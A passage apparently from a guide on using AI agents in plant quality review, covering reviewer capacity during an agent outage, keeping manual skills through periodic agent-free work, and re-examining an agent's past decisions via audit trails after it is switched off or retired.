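Falling back on manual review requires enough reviewers. The quality reviewer from earlier could handle 100 cases a month alone, and an agent that gathered the evidence saved a fifth of the time on each. If the plant uses the saved time to take on 110 cases a month, they fill 88 percent of the reviewer's time with the agent but would need 110 percent without it. During an outage, the backlog would grow by ten cases a month until the agent is running again or the plant finds help.

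Staff also need to remember how to do the work themselves. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills and recommends training that maintains them. A plant could have its reviewers work without the agent for a few days each quarter, which would also show how long the manual process takes.

Switching the agent off doesn't correct its past decisions, so the quality unit has to find the last date on which the agent was known to work properly and re-examine its decisions since then, starting with the cases it closed or downgraded. The audit trail helps with this review if it recorded the inputs, the model version and the limits in force for each decision. Planned retirement of an agent needs the same care, because an investigator may have questions about a batch long after the supplier has deleted the model that helped to review it.
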